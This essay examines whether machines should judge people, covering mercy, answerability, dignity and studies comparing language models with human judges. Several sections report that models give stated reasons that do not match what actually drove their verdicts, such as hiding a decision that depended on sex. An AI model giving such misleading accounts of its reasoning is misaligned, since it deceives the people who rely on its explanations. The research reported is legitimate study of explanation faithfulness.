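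Such a system would plausibly have a right to go on existing, and people would have a right to protection from it. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and others worry that AI rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. In response, Alexander and Simon distinguish a kill-switch, which destroys the system, from an off-switch, which suspends it and stores everything needed to resume it. They argue that American law could permit suspension, with regular safety reviews, on the same principles that permit quarantine, involuntary hospitalization and pretrial detention.

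A system with these rights would be much closer to a defendant than any present software, because officials could not delete it at will. But quarantine is not a punishment, and suspension would be an odd one, because the program would experience none of the time that a prisoner has to live through. Alexander and Simon point out that digital systems pause between clock cycles anyway, so an off-switch only makes a pause longer. The program might still lose something if its projects failed in the meantime or the people it worked with died. Even so, a machine that risked suspension while it sent people to prison would not face the penalties it imposed.

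Permanent deletion is a more serious threat, but a machine that felt nothing would still fail Henderson's requirement of consciousness. Companies are already in this position. Courts can fine them and states can dissolve them, but nobody concludes that a company is fit for jury service. Being exposed to penalties without feeling the loss does not give a decision-maker fellow feeling with the accused or make it a member of the community.

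To build a machine judge that could feel loss, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require, engineers would have to make something that could suffer as prisoners do. Society would then owe it whatever it owes to beings of that kind, perhaps including rest, pay and a fair trial. People want machine judges largely because they are cheap and because a court can run as many as it needs. A machine that could suffer might have neither advantage.

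### Why mercy might resist automation

In 2023, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez tied their argument about mercy to a tradition in the philosophy of criminal justice that they trace from Anaximander through Aristotle to Seneca. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system. If mercy depends on reversible roles and no machine can supply it, there is reason to leave some judgments to humans even if machines become better in every utilitarian respect.

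Seneca shows why the link between role-reversal and mercy is plausible. In *On Mercy*, written for the young emperor Nero, he asks how many of those who investigate crimes would escape conviction under the laws they enforce. A juror who once drove home after a third glass of wine may find it easier to spare a drunk driver. But Seneca also defines mercy as the leniency of a superior towards an inferior in setting punishments, and no court could try Nero. For much of history, the power to pardon belonged to monarchs, the standard example of people whose roles do not reverse. Having risked prosecution may make a judge more merciful, but rulers who face no such risk can show mercy too.

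Much of what people call mercy is really equity, Aristotle's term for correcting a general rule when it gives the wrong result in a case lawmakers did not foresee. The philosophical paper *Mercy* discusses Jones, a drug offender whose sentence President Obama reduced in 2015 to the 16 years she had already served. His stated reason was that the punishment did not fit the crime. If so, the reduction gave Jones what she deserved, and a machine that was good at judging what people deserve could have reached the same sentence.

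According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave on 11 February 2026, justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it. Machines might therefore make outcomes more just and still leave mercy out. The summary calls mercy "far harder to automate", which is more cautious than the 2023 article's claim that it is impossible to automate.

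One possible argument that machines cannot show mercy would apply equally to human judges. If programmers write a rule for when the machine should be merciful, then everyone who meets the rule's conditions has a claim to leniency, and granting it is justice, not mercy. If they have the machine spare people at random, that isn't mercy either. Similarly, a judge who spares one remorseful burglar and not another with the same history either has a reason that separates them or is being arbitrary. The argument also assumes that machines follow stated rules, but nobody writes down in advance how a language model will weigh remorse.

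A better argument concerns who is entitled to be merciful. A creditor can forgive a debt, but her neighbour cannot forgive it for her. If the community has a right to demand punishment, then perhaps only the community can waive it, acting through one of its members. This would explain how the same light sentence could be merciful when a jury chose it but not when a program did. The argument still does not show that a machine could never grant mercy. When a bank's computer writes off a loan under a policy that the directors adopted, the bank has forgiven the debt, and a community might also authorise a machine to forgive in its name. Whether that would count as the community's forgiveness depends on whether citizens can act through a machine at all, which is the same question that arises about self-rule.

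### Doubts about mercy in law

Many philosophers have wanted less mercy in the courts. Kant called the right to pardon the most slippery of a sovereign's rights, and thought rulers should use it only for wrongs done to themselves. He argued that a ruler who pardons someone for robbing or killing another subject wrongs the people the law was meant to protect. Cesare Beccaria, whose work shaped the utilitarian theory of punishment, argued in 1764 that lawmakers should be gentle but the people who carry out the law should be inflexible, since every pardon encourages others to hope for one. Jeremy Bentham thought pardons were necessary to correct harsh laws, but that good laws would make them unnecessary.

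Tuckness and Parrish (2014) argue that mercy held a secure place in western public life for centuries without seeming to contradict justice, until Enlightenment ideas of impartiality and equality made the two seem to conflict. They would like to restore mercy to that place. Gray (2024) describes the opposing view of critics such as Dan Markel, who say that mercy for a killer gives her less punishment than she deserves, treats other offenders unequally and denies the electorate the legitimate results of democratic processes.

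The democratic objection to mercy is awkward for Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, because their own argument relies on self-rule. If citizens have enacted a penalty, a judge who withholds it replaces their decision with one person's compassion. The objection is weaker against a jury, because a jury is a small sample of the citizens.

Jurors sometimes go further and acquit a person they believe to be guilty because they object to the law or its penalty, which is called jury nullification. In the 1850s, some northern juries refused to convict people who had helped slaves escape, which was a crime under the Fugitive Slave Act. Jurors in the United States have this power because prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, though federal judges have not had to tell them about it since *Sparf v. United States* (1895). Automated trials would probably end nullification, because a government is unlikely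 to buy a machine that can disregard its laws.

Losing human leniency would be a loss in some cases and a gain in others. In 1955, an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black fourteen-year-old. A few months later, the men told a magazine that they had killed him. The jurors could presumably imagine themselves in the defendants' place easily, but they did not put themselves in Till's. A machine that convicted on the evidence would have served that community better than the jury did. Role-reversibility between judge and defendant does nothing for the victim, and in a divided society it can reserve leniency for members of the group that dominates juries.

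### Sympathy in human and machine judging

Rachlinski (2015) notes in *Heart Versus Head* that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings towards the parties, although a court in 1897 described tears as legitimate arguments before a jury. Justice Robert Jackson, quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, considered the dispassionate judge a myth, like Santa Claus and the Easter bunny.

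Judges must by law consider an offender's background at sentencing. Meixner (2025) coded what defendants told the court about themselves and combined it with federal sentencing data. An additional 1,000 words about personal circumstances predicted a sentence about 13 percent shorter, and this association mostly did not seem to vary with race or politics. Defendants with more to say may also differ in other ways, so their words may not explain the whole difference. Still, the finding is consistent with the hope that judges respond to a person's story, and it is more encouraging than the Norwegian finding.

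Experiments can test whether judges also respond to a defendant's character where the law tells them not to. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case. The defendant, an army chief, had supplied forces that committed atrocities, and the legal issue was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his aid towards the crimes. Each judge read about either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Spamann and Klöhn also varied whether an earlier decision favoured upholding the conviction or reversing it. This precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by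 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons.

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran then put a language model in the judges' place. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, first reported the results in a working paper, and Posner and Saran (2026), in the published *Judge AI*, added newer models. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions of the case and compared its decisions with those of the 31 judges and of 91 law students who had taken part in a later round. The groups differed most when precedent favoured upholding the conviction:

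| Who decided | Upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction | Upheld the unrepentant defendant's conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 40% | 100% |
| Law students | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |

Only about eight judges read each version, so their percentages are rough, and 25 runs of one model are not equivalent to 25 independent judges. The model also worked from summaries of the longest documents. Still, the contrast is large, and Posner and Saran had trouble removing it by changing the model's instructions. When they told GPT-4o that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too, it wrote opinions that mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks that judges do and perhaps should look beyond the rules, it upheld the conviction every time and gave policy reasons for following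 the precedent. The defendant's character made a measurable difference only when they asked the model to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge.

Results for newer models were mixed. Llama 4 Scout treated the sympathetic defendant more leniently at both randomness settings Posner and Saran tried, and GPT-4.1 did so at one of two. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect, and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated him more harshly at one setting. In 12 of 14 further tests, the models' decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

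War crimes appeals are rare, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment about a car accident. A passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life. Kansas law capped damages for such harm at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied. GPT-5 gave the answer that the experiment's designers considered legally correct in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges gave it 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges were swayed by which party was more likeable. But the judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, though the law called for it in 46%, and they avoided it more often under a flexible legal standard than under a firm rule. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges were trying to do justice to a badly injured woman.

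That looks more like equity than mercy, and it would have left the driver to pay roughly half of the full award out of his own pocket. How often the judges erred is also debatable, as Posner and Saran acknowledge, because a flexible standard may have allowed the judges' answers.

Studies of sentencing and juries also find language models more consistent than people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and the models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, Sun, Zappala and colleagues had three models repeat a mock-jury experiment that varied the defendant's race, social status and number of allegations. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models were more consistent than human jurors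 and slower to convict, but reproduced the same psychological biases. A model that ignores sympathy in a dry legal appeal may therefore still be biased in other cases.

Posner doubts that the models' fidelity to law makes them better judges. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Students lack experience, but that does not mean everything they do differently from judges is a mistake. They may be right to ignore a defendant's likeability when deciding what a statute means. Posner and Saran concede that they have no objective standard for saying whose decisions were better.

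The experiments do not show much mercy from the human judges either. The war crimes judges were deciding whether a man was legally guilty, not how severely to punish him, and they did not disclose what influenced them. The two defendants also differed in nationality, so prejudice may account for part of the gap. If mercy is something a judge openly grants, an unspoken preference for a remorseful Croat over a defiant Serb is a poor example of it. The results from Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 count against any claim that software cannot respond to a sympathetic defendant, but they leave open whether such a response could ever be mercy.

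### When mercy changes the verdict

The appeal to mercy also has difficulty with the equal-results case. Suppose a human court would free Horvat and a machine court would not. He would lose his freedom under the machine court, and that loss is a result. Someone who cares only about results can count it against the machine and ask developers to train a more lenient one. If the machine would have freed him too, his freedom gives no reason to prefer the human court.

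Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could answer that the equal-results case assumes only equal accuracy and consistency. A merciful sentence is by definition lighter than the offender deserves, so a machine could be perfectly accurate and never show mercy. This is correct, but it shows only that other results matter besides accuracy, since a shorter sentence is an effect of the decision whether or not the prisoner deserved it.

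If mercy is to have value beyond its results, that value must lie in the act of sparing someone. Suppose Reed and Cole each leave prison after six years of a ten-year sentence. Reed is released because a program recalculated his term, and Cole because a judge who could have insisted on all ten years decided to let him go. They have served the same time, but only Cole has received mercy. Many people would rather be Cole, and if they are right to, human judgment has a value here that no machine's leniency would replace. That value may be small, since most prisoners would presumably choose release after five years through a program's recalculation over release after six through a judge's mercy.

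## Answerability and the exchange of reasons

In most court cases, the judge has no room for mercy and must find the facts, apply the law and say who has won. Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that replacing the judge with a machine could lose something valuable even in these cases, because the process behind a decision matters as well as its conformity to law. He sets mercy and democracy aside and considers only the rule of law in an undemanding sense, which requires the state to publish clear and stable laws in advance and officials to decide cases by them. He chose this value because machines, which don't get tired or take bribes, seem well suited to serving it.

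### Plato's two doctors

Tasioulas begins with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, hurry from one patient to the next and prescribe by trial and error, "with all the arrogance of a tyrant". They neither explain the illness nor listen to the patient's account of it. The free doctor investigates the origin of the illness, talks with the patient and the patient's friends, learns from them, and prescribes nothing until the patient consents. Plato was arguing that laws should persuade citizens, through opening preambles, as well as command them.

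The free doctor's method is better partly because of its results. Listening to patients improves a diagnosis, and Plato adds that the slave doctor's method makes patients more hostile. But suppose the slave doctor cured just as many people and they liked him just as much. On Tasioulas's view, the free doctor's patients would still be better off in one way, because they would take part in their own cure as people who can understand reasons and act on them. He calls this capacity rational autonomy. Law respects it by letting people learn the rules, plan their lives around them, and count on officials to apply those same rules.

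### What a losing party needs to know

A tenant who loses her home in court will want to know why. Tasioulas raises four questions about the answer a machine could give her. The questions mainly concern deep-learning systems, which find patterns in large amounts of data.

An explanation may be unavailable because the company that built the system keeps its workings secret, or because its own engineers do not know why it reached a particular result.

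Can she grasp it? A table of numerical weights might be a complete explanation and still mean nothing to her.

An explanation of a machine's decision may describe how the machine reached it without justifying it. In a well-known example, a classifier that told pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies turned out to rely on the snow in the background rather than on the animal, though its answers may have been mostly right. Lex Machina, a program that predicts the outcomes of American patent cases, uses facts such as the names of the judge and the law firms. If a court decided cases that way, an inventor who lost might learn that her choice of law firm had counted against her, but not what was wrong with her patent.

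A legal opinion may not give the reasons that actually produced the decision. A machine could pick the winner from statistical patterns and then write a flawless opinion, or a second machine could write it. Eugene Volokh, who would judge machines by whether their opinions persuade expert lawyers, requires only that the opinion support the result, whereas Tasioulas compares an opinion produced this way to fool's gold.

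The cause of a decision matters even when the decision is correct and well defended. One reason is practical, since a machine that identifies huskies by the snow around them will fail when somebody photographs one on a beach. The other reason applies even if the machine never fails. If the reasons in the opinion had no effect on the result, the tenant's replies to those reasons could not have had any either, and her hearing gave her no chance to influence the decision.

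### The syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi bases his case against AI judges on this difference between justifying a decision and causing it. He imagines a court that orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. A Martian physicist could predict the order, word for word, by tracking every particle in the universe. A "syntax monster" could predict it just as well from the patterns of words in earlier documents. If these creatures replaced the judge and Tom asked why he should pay, the true answer would be about particles or word patterns. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave, because that answer isn't even an attempt to justify the order.

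He argues that any system that works by statistical correlation is in the same position, however accurate it becomes, and even if it is conscious and understands every word. Nothing is lost when such a system replaces an economist who forecasts markets, because a forecast, unlike a court's order, needs no moral or legal basis. His standard for human judges is low enough that one who mechanically applies a rule meets it, because a rule is at least the kind of thing that can justify an order. A human judge could repair the machine's decision by hearing the case afresh, but every losing party would have grounds to demand this, which would make the machine redundant.

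The argument concerns only systems that learn from data, and many of the programs that agencies use are closer to the formula that the English courts' program uses to set a debtor's weekly payments. When that program sets a payment, "because the formula requires it" is a true account of what it did.

The argument is also weaker against systems that write out their reasoning. People sometimes object that human judgment comes down to neurons, which don't weigh legal reasons either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that a judge's reasoning is real at a higher level of description than neurons, and that the proper counterpart of neurons is a computer's circuits, not its statistics. But a language model that writes several pages of analysis before it answers seems to have a further level, the analysis itself. If a different statute would have led to different analysis and a different verdict, it is not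 obviously wrong to say that the model relied on the statute. Experiments can test whether changing the statute has this effect, both in models and in judges.

### Human judges are opaque too

A judge may also decide first and look for reasons afterwards. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment, whose reasons never mentioned the defendant's character, may have done so. Three of the 31, as Posner and Saran recount, even wrote reasons for upholding the conviction and then voted to reverse it. Posner and Saran found no such mismatch in GPT-4o's opinions. (The judges had only about an hour, so these may have been slips.)

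*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader doubt with a study of more than 22,000 bail cases in Harris County, Texas, in which 21 magistrates decided whether to release people on a promise to return or to require money first. The study built a decision tree for each magistrate, a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, pending cases and earlier bond violations. For 17 of the 21, the tree matched at least 85% of decisions. That figure overstates how predictable the magistrates were, because the study had already removed the roughly 18% of cases that no good tree could predict. A tree that matched 85% of the rest would match only about 70% of the total.

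Being predictable is not a fault in itself, since a magistrate who refuses release to everyone who has broken bond conditions before is following a rule and can say so. The differences between the magistrates' rules are more troubling. When Manchanda and colleagues compared similar cases before different magistrates, the decisions agreed only about 55% of the time. For many defendants, an honest explanation of why they are in jail would have to include the magistrate's name, much as Lex Machina's predictions do.

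The cases they removed are more encouraging. They read the records of 100 and found some clerical errors, but also cases in which the magistrate knew something the database did not contain. One defendant explained that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him. His reason evidently made a difference, and Plato's free doctor, unlike the slave doctor, gives patients the same chance to be heard. A program given the same explanation might also have released him, but somebody had to ask him for it first.

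Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that if human judges had no real reasons for their decisions, this would discredit courts altogether but would not make machines any better. He adds that we can only suspect that human judges lack real reasons, whereas we know that machines do. These experiments make it more than a suspicion that some judges' reasons are incomplete, though an incomplete reason still meets his low standard. Tasioulas replies that it is always possible for human judges to live up to the ideal, which gives people something to hope for. That hope is worth more where courts act on it, for instance by showing magistrates how their decisions differ from their colleagues'.

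Juries are harder to accommodate because they give no reasons, and nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Stern, a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, infers from the public's acceptance of juries that people may be troubled by the absence of any human and moral framework in machine judging, rather than by missing explanations. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls the jury objection powerful and sketches several replies. One is that juries only settle facts, which need no moral or legal rationale, but he acknowledges that this would let machines serve as jurors. Another is that each juror has reasons, even if they stay secret. If no reply works, he would limit his argument to trials without juries.

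The arguments from answerability and role-reversal also support different choices between juries and judges. Role-reversal favours jurors, but anyone who cares most about receiving reasons should prefer the judge, who has to write them down.

### Whether models' reasons match their decisions

Current language models partly resolve the doubts of 2023. A tenant can ask one why she lost, get a reply in plain English that cites the statute, and then dispute it point by point. In the war crimes experiment, Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges. The losing party can now read an explanation that she understands and that gives the right kind of reasons to justify a decision, though those reasons may not be what produced the decision.

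One of Posner and Saran's further tests shows that the reasons a model gives can differ from the factors that affect its decisions. When they told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, changing the precedent no longer had a clear effect on its decisions, but it still cited precedent in 89% of its explanations.

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) looked for the same gap in seven models whose weights anyone can download. They kept the facts of a case fixed and changed the law the model had to apply. For example, a model might decide whether prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters had violated his right to private life, and then whether they had violated the ban on torture. The models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers, but in the main set of human rights comparisons, six of them changed their verdicts only 31% to 59% of the time.

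An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the staff might have violated both rights or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also picked out contract cases in which the two questions had different correct answers, so the verdict should always have changed. The models changed it in 50% to 67% of these cases. Each model had only twelve such cases, and all the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

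Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including the leading ones of late 2025, on questions about health, business and ethics. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. A model might decide whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. They measured the benefit as a share of the improvement that was possible:

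gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations of its own answers draw on some information outsiders lack about how it decides.

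But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five models that made predictions. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal, but it chose to swerve when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women. A judge who did this would have given a respectable reason for a decision that actually depended on sex.

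It is unclear how far progress will close the gap. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that with each doubling in model size, the changes a model proposed to a text altered its own answer 12 points more often, but Mayne and colleagues saw no clear trend with size among commercial models. Training may help. *JPO* (2026), a study of models that predict criminal judgments, found that its example explanations had worked backwards from the known verdict. When the explanations were required to reason forwards, the trained model responded much more consistently to changes in decisive facts, such as the quantity of drugs. How to measure such improvements is also disputed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit language models, partly because the same question can produce different answers and explanations on different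 runs.

This evidence supports Tasioulas's worry that a machine's opinion may not reveal what decided the case. It also weakens any claim that the opinion must be unconnected to the decision, since it shows a partial connection that varies between models. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could say that a model's response to a changed statute is only one more correlation, but the comparison with human judges is awkward for him. In the original war crimes experiment, reversing the precedent lowered GPT-4o's rate of upholding convictions by about 22 percentage points and had no detectable effect on the federal judges. With so few judges, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it gives no reason to think that the law influenced them more than it influenced the model.

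### Standing behind a decision

Even if engineers solved this problem, so that every reason a machine gave was one that had produced its decision, Tasioulas thinks the machine would still not be answerable. A human judge commits herself to the law as a source of reasons for both her and the parties to act, to deciding in accordance with it, and to her particular decision as what it requires. Because she has made these commitments, she can take responsibility, and the parties and the public can call on her to justify herself. He argues that a machine cannot stand back and consider whether to make any of these commitments.

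He believes that answerability has intrinsic value because people can appreciate it in a judge whose decision they strongly reject, and because some want their day in court even when they expect to lose. These cases show that the value of answerability doesn't depend on winning, but it could still depend on some other result. A losing party may think, for example, that judges take more care over decisions they must answer for. If a machine took just as much care, she would still miss having someone who could say, "I decided that you must leave your home, and I believe the law required it." Some people would value that a great deal, while others would rather not meet the person who evicted them.

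One objection is that people already answer for machines, since engineers choose the training data and officials choose to buy and use the system. Tasioulas accepts that their responsibility is real but says it is of a different kind. A minister can defend a benefits program's error rate to everyone it affects. But if Mrs Hall asks why the program stopped her payments, the minister may be able to say only that it is usually right, which doesn't explain the decision in her case. Tasioulas's reply is convincing for systems that learn their own criteria. It is weaker for a fixed formula, because the people who wrote it chose what would happen to anyone in Mrs Hall's position and can defend that choice to her. An official who signs a machine's draft may also be able to answer for it, if the official has really considered the case.

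Whether a machine could ever commit itself is less settled than Tasioulas suggests. He assumes that AI pursues goals it cannot question, such as making as many paper clips as possible. Language models don't fit that description well, since they readily produce arguments against a statute or their own instructions. But producing an argument doesn't bind anyone to it. If a judge decides one way in March and the other way in May on the same facts, lawyers will expect her to explain the change. By May, a language model may have no record of the March case, and its developer may have replaced it. Engineers could make a machine consistent by giving it a lasting record and having it follow its own precedents, but Tasioulas would still want to know whether the machine had committed itself to following them.

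### Being guided by the same reasons

Tasioulas also values what he calls reciprocity. A shopkeeper, for example, reads the law on refunds and adjusts her business to it. If a customer sues her, the judge decides the case by the same law. Both have used their own reasoning to follow the same standard, and each can expect the other to have done so. The shopkeeper argues that she complied, and the judge shows in the written decision that her argument was considered.

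Answerability is different from the reciprocal vulnerability in the role-reversal argument. If a country gave its judges lifelong immunity from prosecution and they went on applying the law conscientiously, they and the defendants would be guided by the same reasons but would not face the same penalties. A juror who decides by tossing a coin is in the opposite position, since he could be put on trial himself but has given the defendant no reason. A machine that could commit itself to the law but could never suffer in prison might therefore meet Tasioulas's condition but not Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's.

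The legal philosopher R. A. Duff applies a similar idea to criminal trials. Tasioulas cites the third volume of *The Trial on Trial* (2007), which Duff wrote with several colleagues, for the view that a trial has value as a process of calling offenders to account, not just as a way of finding out who is guilty. On Duff's account, the court addresses the defendant as a citizen accused of a public wrong, who must answer the charge before fellow citizens and, if it is proved, answer to them for the crime.

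This helps to explain why courts do not try people who are too ill to understand the charge. Accuracy is part of the reason, because such defendants cannot help their lawyers and might be wrongly convicted. But suppose a camera clearly recorded a man committing a robbery, and he developed severe dementia before the trial. Convicting him would be accurate, but there would be little point in demanding an answer he could not give.

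Duff's theory requires something of the person asking as well as the person answering. Citizens owe one another an account of their crimes, but it is hard to see how they could owe one to a machine. A machine might put the community's questions to the defendant, as a letter can deliver a summons, and a language model could follow up on the replies. The defendant would still be answering to the community, so some person would need to hear the answers. If nobody read the transcript, the machine could establish guilt, but nobody would have called the defendant to account.

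How much reciprocity matters depends on the case. Someone on trial for killing a neighbour has far more to explain to fellow citizens than a driver who overstays at a parking meter. Reciprocity also covers some people whom role-reversal leaves out. Tasioulas thinks it holds both among members of a political community and among human beings in general, so a foreigner who can never sit on a jury still has a claim to a judge who is guided by the same reasons. He accepts that machine judges may still be justified in some cases, because better or cheaper decisions may outweigh what people lose. He also accepts that reciprocity may have no value where the law is grossly unjust or courts routinely misapply it.

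## Dignity: being judged, treated or killed by a machine

A judge can apply the law correctly, stand by her decision and explain it to the defendant while making it plain that she thinks he is worthless. She would be answerable in Tasioulas's sense, but he would still have a complaint, which people usually express in terms of dignity. Many people make a similar complaint about machines. They think software that sentences people, refuses them treatment or kills them treats them as less than persons, even when it decides correctly.

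People disagree about what "dignity" means and whether the word is useful. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey reviews the debate over dignity and weapons. She quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who called dignity a "squishy, subjective notion", and cites the bioethicist Ruth Macklin, who thought that medical ethics could drop the term without losing anything. Part of the difficulty is that people use the word for at least three different things.

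### Three senses of dignity

Dignity can mean the equal worth that all people have because they are human. Nobody can gain or lose dignity in this sense, and Germany's constitution opens by declaring it inviolable. Dignity can also mean respectful treatment, which people often don't get. A guard who makes a prisoner crawl for his food treats him without dignity, but the prisoner's worth is unchanged. Sharkey uses this distinction to reconcile two things people say: that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, and that nobody can take a person's dignity away. Both are true if the camps denied prisoners respectful treatment but did not change their worth.

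Lastly, an office can carry dignity. People stand when a judge enters the courtroom because of her office, and she can disgrace that office by taking bribes.

Nothing can reduce a person's equal worth, so the objection to machine judges has to be that a decision by a machine fails to respect that worth. This needs an argument, because a machine's decision can be correct, thorough and politely worded. Lim (2019) points out in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question.

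### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka considers high-stakes decisions by people who already have duties to the person affected, as judges have to defendants, doctors to patients and citizens to one another. She argues that handing these decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity even if human experts would agree with every decision the AI made.

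Her argument starts from a distinction that the philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in 1977. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or achievements, and people can deserve more or less of it. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding what to do. A judge may have a very low opinion of a burglar but still owes him recognition respect because he is a person.

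Suppose a court is about to send a woman to prison for life, and a program can work out the sentence that the law and the facts support. On Susienka's view, somebody still has to endorse that sentence for this woman, knowing what it will do to her life, which might include missing her children's entire upbringing. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. If the judge only reads out the program's sentence, nobody has borne that weight, and the court has treated one of the gravest moments of the woman's life as administration. This objection differs from the familiar worry that nobody will be accountable when a machine errs, because it would remain even if the sentence were correct and the law had settled in advance who would be responsible for any mistake.

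Susienka argues that a court that put everyone before the same unbiased machine would treat them all the same without recognising any of them. Recognition, as she understands it, requires someone to see the defendant as a human being of equal worth who is in a vulnerable position. She therefore rejects the view that such a court would treat people as equals.

Susienka also thinks that the person deciding should share that vulnerability, because experiencing it makes compassion possible and allows a decision-maker to express respect sincerely. Her condition covers some people whom the role-reversal argument excludes for lacking reciprocal vulnerability. A judge whom nobody could prosecute can still fall ill, lose a child and die. A citizen on a jury could never commit the crime of returning to the country after deportation, but knows what it is like to be kept from family.

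How much a machine lacks depends on what "grasping the stakes" means. If it means knowing the consequences, a language model that has read the whole file could list more of them than a tired judge. Susienka's argument requires an understanding that comes only from living through loss, or at least being able to. She holds that AI has no self-consciousness, emotion or body of the relevant kind, and she doubts that this will change soon. She also argues that even a machine that could grasp the stakes in this way would lack the obligations that people have to one another, so people would still have to ask whether they may pass their own duty on to it.

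### Judges who feel nothing

Part of Susienka's argument is against judging people by statistics. She objects to a decision based on her postcode or her parents' actions, and says that she deserves "a judgment about my case", not a report about people who resemble her in a few respects. This is a fair complaint against a crude scoring system, whether a machine or a clerk adds up the score. Human judges generalise too, as when a magistrate refuses release to everyone who has broken bond conditions. And a language model that reads a defendant's letter about caring for his mother is, at least to some extent, dealing with his case. Susienka also claims that we can learn nothing about an individual from probabilities. That is too strong, because a patient deciding whether to have an operation has good reason to ask how many people survive it.

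A harder problem is that human judges often fail to provide what she asks for. She accepts this and thinks it is a fault in them, since a life-changing decision about someone else "ought not leave us cold". But suppose one judge, Adams, lies awake before passing a long sentence. Another, Brody, sleeps soundly because other people's troubles have never moved him, though he listens carefully, asks the same questions and imposes the same sentence in the same words. A husband who only pretends to love his wife wrongs her even if she never finds out, but he promised her love, whereas a judge promises a fair and attentive hearing. Brody may be a cold man, but it is hard to believe that his coldness wronged everyone he has sentenced.

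If Brody did nothing wrong, dignity requires a judge to pay attention and exercise judgment, but not to feel anything. Susienka's objection to machines would then have to be that they cannot understand what they are deciding or take responsibility for it. That objection is serious, but Tasioulas's account of answerability already includes much of it.

### What happens to those who hand decisions over

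Susienka also argues that people who hand these decisions to machines degrade their own dignity. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracy depends on every mature person taking part in forming the values by which people live together. Dewey feared that people who felt shut out would lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. Susienka similarly expects that if AI infers from citizens' data what they want and acts on it, they would come to believe they have nothing to contribute and would lose abilities they stopped using.

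People who apply a law also have a reason to keep asking whether it is a good one. A judge who has to send a nineteen-year-old to prison for ten years may wonder whether that is too long. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argued that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A machine could apply the ten-year term thousands of times without anyone having to face that question.

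These are mostly predictions about results, so they give human judgment instrumental value. A society could test them, and perhaps avoid the harm by having citizens regularly review a sample of the machine's sentences. Susienka also claims that, whatever the effects, someone who casts off this responsibility treats herself as less than her dignity demands. That may be true of a judge who signs whatever the program produces because she can't be bothered to read it. It is much less plausible of a doctor who lets a program choose a dose because it makes fewer mistakes, since she may be doing what her duty to the patient requires. If she refused to use a more accurate program in order to protect her own dignity, she would expose the patient to a greater risk of error.

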